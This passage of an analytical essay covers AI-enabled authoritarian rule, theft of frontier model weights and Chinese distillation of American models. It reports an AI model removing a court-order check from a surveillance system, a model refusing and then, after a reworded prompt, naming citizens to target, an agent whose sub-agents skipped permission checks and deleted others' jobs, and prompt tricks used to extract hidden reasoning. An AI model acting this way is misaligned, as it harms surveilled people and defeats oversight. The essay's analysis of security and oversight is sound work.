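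Foreign competition can also force a closed society to change without persuading anyone. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but started to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime that froze its technology to protect its values would run the same risk. The third step of the lock-in argument therefore requires the regime to have no serious rival. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview written for people choosing a career, likewise says that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and describes the whole path to lasting totalitarian rule as a series of unlikely steps.

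But a dictatorship can last a long time without dominating other countries. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, beside a much richer democracy and through a famine in the 1990s. AI could also weaken Caplan's dilemma. A government that used AI to do its research could keep up with foreign technology without sending its brightest young people abroad, and the AI could learn about life in South Korea without necessarily becoming disloyal. Nuclear weapons could deter invasion.

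A free rival therefore makes permanent rule less likely but doesn't guarantee that a dictatorship will fall within a person's lifetime. If the United States prevented China from conquering other countries, it would preserve outside pressure for change in China but wouldn't free anyone there. Likewise, if the United States had no rivals left and its own democracy then failed, no free country would be strong enough to put pressure on it.

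### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government. It uses 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

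Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much something normally varies). Because something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have raised both unrest and purchases, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the part of the unrest they could predict from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

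The researchers also tested whether the AI reduced unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so instead of simply comparing prefectures, the researchers looked at the effect of weather that tends to bring on unrest. This weather caused less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some places being richer or more modern.

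Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired had skilled desk jobs. The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of a first contract that followed high unrest, a company was producing about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI for repression can thus help fund better AI, which it can then use to repress more.

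Beraja and colleagues studied local unrest, which rarely threatens the national government, so their evidence can't show whether AI would stop a plot among senior leaders. They don't conclude that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their evidence also predates current models, which can read and write, not only recognise faces.

### Xinjiang

The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which issued almost 40 percent of the security agencies' AI contracts in Xinjiang. The study is therefore less informative about the region where Chinese surveillance has been most severe. According to Anthropic, security agencies there have systematically combined facial recognition, biometric data collection and communications monitoring, which has allowed repression on a scale that people alone could not have achieved.

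In Xinjiang, though, AI has extended the reach of human enforcers rather than replaced them. People still had to detain Uyghurs and guard the camps. *Situational Awareness* points out that China as a whole still relies on older methods, such as recruiting citizens to report on their neighbours. Xinjiang is strong evidence that a government can use AI to control a minority very tightly, but not that it would no longer need loyal police.

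### State surveillance with Claude

More recent cases show AI replacing analysts and engineers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes surveillance operations that used the company's Claude models between January and July.

In Mali, one person, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system could identify people by their voices and flag anyone who used encryption. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At this person's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. If people had done this work, a clerk or engineer might have insisted on seeing the court order.

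In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies ran 16 Claude accounts. The organisation behind one unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built a browser extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that collected people's identities from social networks.

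Anthropic found several operations in China that used AI. With an AI assistant, a single office collecting intelligence on religious groups could produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to try to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters, and looked for targets who still had family in Xinjiang. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI to produce its daily briefings on dissidents abroad.

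The people these systems replaced could have leaked documents, worked slowly or quit. But the systems arrested no one, and the governments still needed officers to act on the reports. Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, could see only how people used its own models, and is sometimes unsure who was behind an account. It also campaigns for a larger American lead over China, which such cases help to justify. Still, the details are specific, and the company admits several failures of its own safeguards, which it had no commercial reason to invent.

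### Honest information

Subordinates who fear a dictator tend to hide bad news. Bayesian Investor's 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* quotes the book's chapter on totalitarianism as saying that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways they deal better with those they take seriously. Surveillance could help by exposing problems that local officials conceal from the central government, and an AI adviser would have no career to protect by hiding them.

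One of the Chinese cases shows how a dictatorship that uses AI could still be poorly informed. A contractor, probably working for government clients, used Claude to summarise 15 to 30 or more news articles a day for officials. The contractor told it to recast critical reporting and to put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". An official who read those briefings would have learned less about foreign opinion than from reading the articles. People who know a machine is monitoring them also hide what they think, which makes the surveillance less informative.

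A dictator could keep an uncensored model for private use, but it would still need accurate data, and the dictator would have to tolerate its answers. Bad information probably threatens good government more than it threatens the dictator's survival. If robots can put down any revolt, a ruler can make terrible economic mistakes and stay in power, as long as no foreign rival exploits those mistakes.

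### Trusting the people who build the AI

Secret loyalties threaten dictators as well as democracies, and an engineer who could plant one in the robots would threaten the ruler as much as any general could. Insiders could therefore still stage a coup, though fewer of them would have the means. The dictator could require several people to approve any change to the robots, but would then have to share power with them. Svolik explains that such arrangements often fail because a dictatorship has no independent authority that can make the ruler and the ruler's allies keep their agreements, so each side relies on the threat of violence.

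AI might eventually check other AI for hidden loyalties, but somebody would have to build and test the first trusted system. The generals might also act against the dictator before robots replaced them, but Svolik's account of how Stalin became all-powerful shows how a dictator could keep them from doing so. Allies who aren't sure a rebellion would succeed may let the leader take a little more power, and after several such steps they are too weak to resist. A dictator could introduce robot soldiers just as gradually.

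Permanent rule doesn't require a single dictator. A party committee that controlled the AI jointly might preserve the party's rule while the committee's members came and went. It would have to prevent any member from taking sole control, which is difficult, but China's Communist Party has sometimes managed it without AI. Svolik credits the regular meetings and formal rules of the party's top bodies with helping senior leaders monitor one another.

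Governments that use foreign AI also depend on a company that may refuse to help, though they may not need that help once a tool is built. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, and Claude refused some of their requests. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, and Claude refused, but when the user tried a different prompt, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". In Mali, the surveillance system ran on the government's own machines with a local model, so the ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but left the system working.

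### Losing control of the AI

A dictator, like people who stage a coup with AI, could end up with too few human helpers to keep the AI in check. Some rulers may therefore want to keep people in command of at least part of their forces, and those people could one day refuse an order.

Finnveden and his co-authors think that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the likely alternative to human lock-in is a world that AI rules. In that world, the population would not regain the power that the dictator lost.

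## Whether American laboratories can stop foreign states from stealing their models

A government that wanted superintelligence for conquest or repression would not have to build it if it could steal it from an American laboratory. Its spies could take the weights, which are a file, or the algorithmic secrets, which are ideas, so a laboratory has to guard the two differently.

### Weights and secrets

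A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the laboratory's work at once. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, but *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to work that out from the stolen file.

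A model's weights are easier to guard than its architecture or training method. The weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and someone may notice. Most employees only need to use the model, which they can do through software that never gives them the weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture or a training method, and many more people need to know these to do their jobs. This is partly why Nevo and colleagues limited their study to weights.

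Aschenbrenner nevertheless thought in 2024 that the secrets were more urgent, mainly because of timing. He concedes in *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much. But the laboratories were already developing the methods they would use for far stronger models, such as new ways for models to learn by trial and error or from data that AI produces. A state that stole those methods in 2024 could use them in every later training run. The leading laboratories had also stopped publishing their advances, so he expected them to pull years ahead of China if they could keep those advances secret.

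Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it was unsuitable. With no published figure to correct the mistake, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The German project also had far less money than the American one, so secrecy was probably not the only reason it failed.

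By December 2026, the laboratories' model weights deserved at least as much attention as their training secrets. The automated AI researcher that Aschenbrenner fears China will steal was closer to being built than it had been in 2024, and a government that stole an unreleased model could use it immediately, without first learning how to train one as capable.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

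| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, regular software updates, a second step at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, stronger encryption, outside security reviews |
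| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and disloyal employees | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access to the weights, approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Operations that a top state can mount over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while chips use them |
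| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations that a state puts ahead of all others | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

The higher levels also require independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that a laboratory is still safe if one fails. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent and eight about 0.4 percent. But if one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker needs only to recruit that administrator.

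Nevo and colleagues developed the levels by interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed widely about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements about what should work, and a laboratory could meet every requirement and still have its weights stolen.

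In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because laboratories would need hardware that nobody had yet developed. It suggested that the strictest measures might take about five years to develop and install. On that schedule, a laboratory that started in 2024 would be ready around 2029, a year after Anthropic expects transformative AI to exist.

### The 38 routes to the weights

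Nevo and colleagues found 38 distinct ways to steal weights and grouped them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the laboratory's computers, usually by exploiting a software flaw
- stealing or guessing login details
- breaking the system that controls access
- avoiding that system, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software (distillation also belongs here)
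- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on them
- entering a building secretly or by force
- compromising a supplier
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

In most cases, a laboratory can lose its weights if it is vulnerable to just one of the 38 attack routes. Flawless software won't protect them if an engineer takes a bribe. Some routes are also cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into.

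RAND judged that eight of the routes were probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. Governments can prepare for years before they choose a target. A state that has already stockpiled undisclosed software flaws can use them against a laboratory at little extra cost, so an estimate of the cost of breaking in from scratch understates the danger. According to figures RAND collected, the FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. A laboratory at SL3 may therefore be unable to stop even a small rogue state.

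The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Both are unlikely in California, but a foreign government could seize a data centre on its own soil. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's wish to keep the largest data centres in the United States.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

One of the SL4 measures is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and the only link to the outside world carries at most 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the file would take

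2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds

or about 231 days. The thief would have to go unnoticed for more than seven months, and a better model might be available by then. The limit needs to be in the hardware because an intruder who controlled the software could turn off a software limit.

The calculation assumes that data can leave through only one link. If a laboratory ran the model on 1,000 servers, each with its own link and the same limit, a thief who controlled all of them could copy the file in about five and a half hours. Storing each weight less precisely could also shrink the file, usually with some loss in the model's quality. Halving the file's size would cut the 231 days to 116.

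A strict limit is most practical when the model has few users. 100 kilobytes a second is roughly 17,000 words a second, which is enough for a research team but far too little for a service with millions of customers. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it would prevent theft with hardly any effect on legitimate users, while others thought it would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

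The limit would barely protect algorithmic secrets, because a 50-kilobyte description of a training method could be sent out in half a second. It also would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, or a hacker from copying weights stored somewhere less secure. Someone with a stolen password could still use the model without taking the file, or collect its answers for distillation, since the laboratory has to send answers out anyway.

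### How secure the laboratories are

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3 and well below what they would need against China.

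Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). RAND thanked Neuberger, among other experts, for contributing to its 2024 report, so she is not a completely independent judge of laboratories that fall short of RAND's scale.

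Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise grade, because an outsider can't easily see how many employees have access to the weights or whether anyone reads the security logs. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

Other outside estimates are similar. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. In a talk called *Security*, the researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were between finishing SL2 and firmly reaching SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4. She pointed out that none of this was public, so these estimates may all miss the same things.

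What Anthropic has said about its own security matters more than the dispute over SL3. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk report the company published that month. Anthropic's security is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine several newly discovered software flaws. An earlier version of its policy did cover state hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. The company does not claim it could stop a determined Chinese operation, and it says no other frontier developer could either.

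Anthropic lists ten protections for its model weights. For example, two people must approve any access, and hardware keys, limits on outgoing data and a list of permitted programs make copying harder. But Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, without saying which six. That may deny attackers useful information, but it also keeps the public from judging how well the protections work.

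Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. It is renting computing power from more providers, and some are less secure than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies are improving their defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to distil its models or open fraudulent accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The August report also describes a failure of monitoring inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, which a spy would be careful to avoid. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the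 incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses AI on sensitive machines.

### Break-ins and stolen access

Outsiders have got into laboratories' systems without taking any weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at its data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights or customer data.

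The contractors could use Mythos Preview only while Anthropic kept it running and their key kept working. Someone who had stolen the weights could have gone on using the model indefinitely, removed its safeguards and passed copies to others. But two weeks with a model that finds software flaws could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also needed a tip to discover the problem, which is worrying. The companies that supply Anthropic with human feedback employ roughly 50,000 people, and Anthropic relies on those companies to vet them.

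Hackers may find technical secrets easier to steal than weights, because employees discuss their work. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to Attack Surface AI. The startups that Harjas mentions got past laboratories' outer defenses within hours, but they didn't show that they could have reached the weights, which a well-run laboratory keeps behind further defenses.

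To show how easy theft can be, Aschenbrenner cites a Google employee whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI code to take to China. The man had copied the code into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner says he was caught only because he also did conspicuous things, such as founding a startup in China. Yet Aschenbrenner thought Google probably had the best security of any AI laboratory.

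### The forecast of leaks

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes his forecast.

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they kept their secrets, but Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months. Theft could explain the smaller lead, but so could distillation, independent discovery or the recruitment of former employees of American companies. Aschenbrenner had heard that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs.

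China's lag doesn't show that American secrets are safe, because a country that had stolen every American method but had far fewer chips would probably still be some months behind. The investor Marc Andreessen goes much further than Aschenbrenner and says he assumes that China gets "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, but he gave no evidence for this.

Companies have lost control of valuable models before. Nevo and colleagues cite leaked models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one of which was among the most capable of its time. Both leaks were widely known because the weights became public. A government that stole weights would try to keep the theft secret, because otherwise the laboratory might fix its security and other countries might try to steal or destroy the copy.

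The lack of any public report of a major theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most of the advanced intrusions that states carry out last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told its researchers that the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-funded operations. Suppose that in 2024 someone thought there was a 50 percent chance of a serious theft within two years, and that the public would have heard of such a theft by now only one time in five. These are invented numbers, but with them, hearing nothing should reduce the estimate only to

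(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

or 44 percent. The forecast is also hard to judge because Aschenbrenner didn't say which breakthroughs would count as key. If Chinese spies learned one important method but not the others, he and his critics could both claim to have been right.

### Slower research

Better security makes research slower. Researchers who need permission for each experiment, or who can't discuss their work with colleagues on another team, will get less done. Rosen says companies would need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could delay new models.

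Aschenbrenner argues that security might slow a laboratory by 10 percent, but that the United States would be much better off keeping 90 percent of its progress than having China steal all of it. His comparison assumes that security stops all theft and that without it China gets everything.

A less extreme comparison still favours modest security. Working at 90 percent of normal speed for two years would set a laboratory back about 2.4 months. Suppose the United States is ten months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. The precautions would then be worthwhile if they reduced the chance of such a theft by more than 24 percentage points. But if stricter rules slowed research by 30 percent, the delay would be 7.2 months, and the rules would have to reduce the chance by more than 72 points. On these assumptions, the strictest security could lose more of the lead than it saved, though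 this leaves out the danger that a rogue state might steal the weights.

Laboratories can reduce the burden of security by applying the heaviest restrictions only to the people who handle the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND proposes giving most researchers a secure interface that lets them work with the model but not copy it.

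This works less well for algorithmic secrets, because researchers can't improve a method without knowing what it is. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can still be protected, because only a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know exactly how to implement any particular breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. He points to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could reveal the essentials to a competitor in an hour. But trading firms' competitors, unlike foreign states, can't tap phones or threaten people's families.

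He also thinks laboratories should start tightening security early. If the government imposes strict security all at once when superintelligence is close, research will slow much more than if laboratories had tightened their rules gradually. Anthropic has already delayed its next training run partly to improve security.

### Vetting researchers

The strictest rules in *Situational Awareness* concern people. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in secure rooms and take regular integrity tests, in addition to the vetting and monitoring he expects of a government project. RAND's SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests for employees. Some researchers would resign rather than work under these rules, and a foreign laboratory might hire them.

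Many researchers at American laboratories were born in China, and the Chinese government could put pressure on relatives who still live there. Excluding these researchers would remove one way for Chinese spies to get in, but the United States would lose their talent, and they might go to work for Chinese competitors. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist and took away his security clearance. He went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

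Birthplace is also a poor guide to loyalty. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who did enormous damage to American intelligence by spying for Moscow, were born in the United States and had passed government vetting. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, would catch some disloyal employees whom background checks miss. Such rules would also protect honest employees, since there is less point in threatening someone who can't take the weights alone.

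### Serving customers

A model is safest from theft on a network with no outside connection, but customers couldn't use it there. RAND did not think that the products available in 2024 could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 plan makes an exception to isolation for models in commercial use and calls for new hardware that would let customers send questions and receive answers without exposing the weights.

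Aschenbrenner warns that laboratories may guard the machines that train a model but neglect the ones that run it. The machines that run it will probably be much more numerous, and they also hold complete copies of the weights, often in many data centres and sometimes in other companies' buildings. During an intelligence explosion, a laboratory would be under great pressure to run its automated researchers on these machines as well.

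Limiting who may use a model doesn't necessarily make its weights safer from theft. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking abilities, but Fable 5, which it sells to the public, has identical weights and stronger filters, according to ai.rud.is. A thief who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without the filters that Anthropic relies on to make the public version safe.

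A laboratory could keep its most capable model on an isolated network for its own research and sell weaker ones. It would then lose revenue it needs to buy chips, and the public would know less about what the strongest models can do.

### Who should set the rules

A laboratory that spends heavily on security may lose customers to one that doesn't, although the whole country benefits if neither loses its weights. This is the main argument for rules that apply to all laboratories. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, studies seven sets of American security rules, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and then compares four ways to organise security for AI.

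| Approach | Who has to comply | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Conditions for selling to the government | Companies that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
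| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Low |

Mandatory standards offer the best chance of stopping state attackers, according to Mitch and colleagues. Congress would have to pass a law and create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. The institute's inspectors could visit laboratories, government hackers would try to break in, and a company that failed badly enough might have to suspend operations. The standards would burden companies, and fixed rules could hold back research or become outdated.

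Making security a condition of government contracts would be quicker, because it wouldn't require a new law. But it would affect only companies that want to sell to the government and are allowed to. For example, it would have given Anthropic little reason to comply while President Trump's order against the company was in force.

Industry certification would use the companies' technical knowledge, but the companies would probably set easier standards to persuade one another to join. Self-regulation would cost the companies least, and the government could still help by sharing intelligence about hackers, checking employees' backgrounds and testing companies' defences. Rosen wants laboratories to see classified assessments of the threats they face, which would be possible under any of the four approaches.

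Aschenbrenner would go further and have the government protect the most capable models itself. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China, if it made stealing the weights its first priority, could probably succeed despite an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. This is one person's estimate, but companies seem to need help. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might be unable to meet its own higher security standards alone and cited RAND's judgement about SL5, according to Learn Anthropic.

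Government facilities can also fail to keep secrets. Foreign hackers have stolen 22 million security clearance files from the US government, and American intelligence agencies have lost some of their own hacking tools. The Manhattan Project had guards, fences and censors, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. A single facility would also put the best models in one place for spies to target, and raise the question of who commands it.

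The United States has so far chosen something closer to self-regulation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in September.

The auditors could help determine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3 if the companies let them examine security and show them the internal systems that RAND did not see. But the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. And since the commitments are voluntary, a company with poor results could probably keep training and selling models while it decided how to respond.

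## Whether China can be stopped from copying American models or building its own

Even if nobody could steal a laboratory's weights, a competitor could still train a model on the answers the laboratory sends to its customers. Chinese companies can also build models from scratch, but they need many chips to do so. American policy tries to hinder both, and so far it has slowed China without stopping it.

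### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible token a probability. Distillation trains a developer's own model to give higher probabilities to the tokens in a stronger model's saved answers. In the usual method, training reduces the average of

−log p

over all the saved tokens, where p is the probability that the developer's model gives to the token the stronger model wrote. If p is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. If training raises p to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.1. The developer ends up with a different file that behaves in a similar way, without ever having seen the stronger model's weights.

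*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes several ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The stronger model can write new problems and solutions, reveal its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer), remove errors from the weaker model's training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. With grading, the weaker model finds its own solutions and learns which ones worked, instead of imitating the stronger model. A developer that used an American model as a grader could therefore end up with a model that beat the American one at some tasks.

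American companies hide or summarise their models' chain of thought because it is so useful for training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Chinese laboratories had obtained Claude's anyway. One sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back into the full text.

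Distillation can transfer abilities beyond the subjects its user asked about, because reasoning is useful for nearly every task. In Anthropic's experiments, distilled models could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the answers they were trained on contained little about either subject. Claude's safeguards did not transfer. The Chinese state can also obtain these abilities. Its army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and according to CNAS, a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek.

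A company that distils an American model doesn't get the American laboratory's chips, researchers or training methods, and if it relies on imitation, it has to wait for the next American release. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned in April that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should not trust the resulting models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He gave no test results to support this. And once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from its model instead, and no American can detect that.

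### The scale of the campaigns

Anthropic's September report attributes campaigns to several Chinese companies. The periods differ, so the daily averages, calculated from Anthropic's totals, are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
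| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In February Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting a total of 16 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If the three companies collected equal shares, each got 8 to 21 times the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in the stage of R1's training in which the model imitated good answers. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long on average, they would contain 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. Much of that text may be useless for training, but Anthropic found that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

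Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen model. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model architectures. As American models get better at AI research, a Chinese laboratory can gain more just by being a customer.

Some of the exchanges came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and that request also went to Claude.

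Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but American government agencies have made similar ones. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also said DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had distilled, which would mean that the model that surprised Washington in January 2025 relied more on American spending than it seemed to.

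The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. They had held classified briefings, but they also drew on the September advisory and consulted American AI developers. Because the three accounts overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

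### The replies

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed the White House's accusations in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai reads the accusations as a sign that the United States will aim its next export controls and sanctions at models and algorithms. That may be right, but the accusations could still be true.

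Some American companies also object to the campaign against distillation. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with the unauthorised taking of data. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face co-signed it. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). In August Meta released an open-weight model and publicly described how it had used distillation to train it.

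The law on distillation is unclear. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to act on. American laboratories are also defending themselves against authors, artists and publishers who say the companies trained on their work without permission, which makes it awkward for them to argue that nobody may learn from their models' answers. The legal case against unauthorized access is simpler, because opening accounts with stolen credit cards and false identities is fraud whatever the user does with the answers.

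### Kimi K3 and the size of the lead

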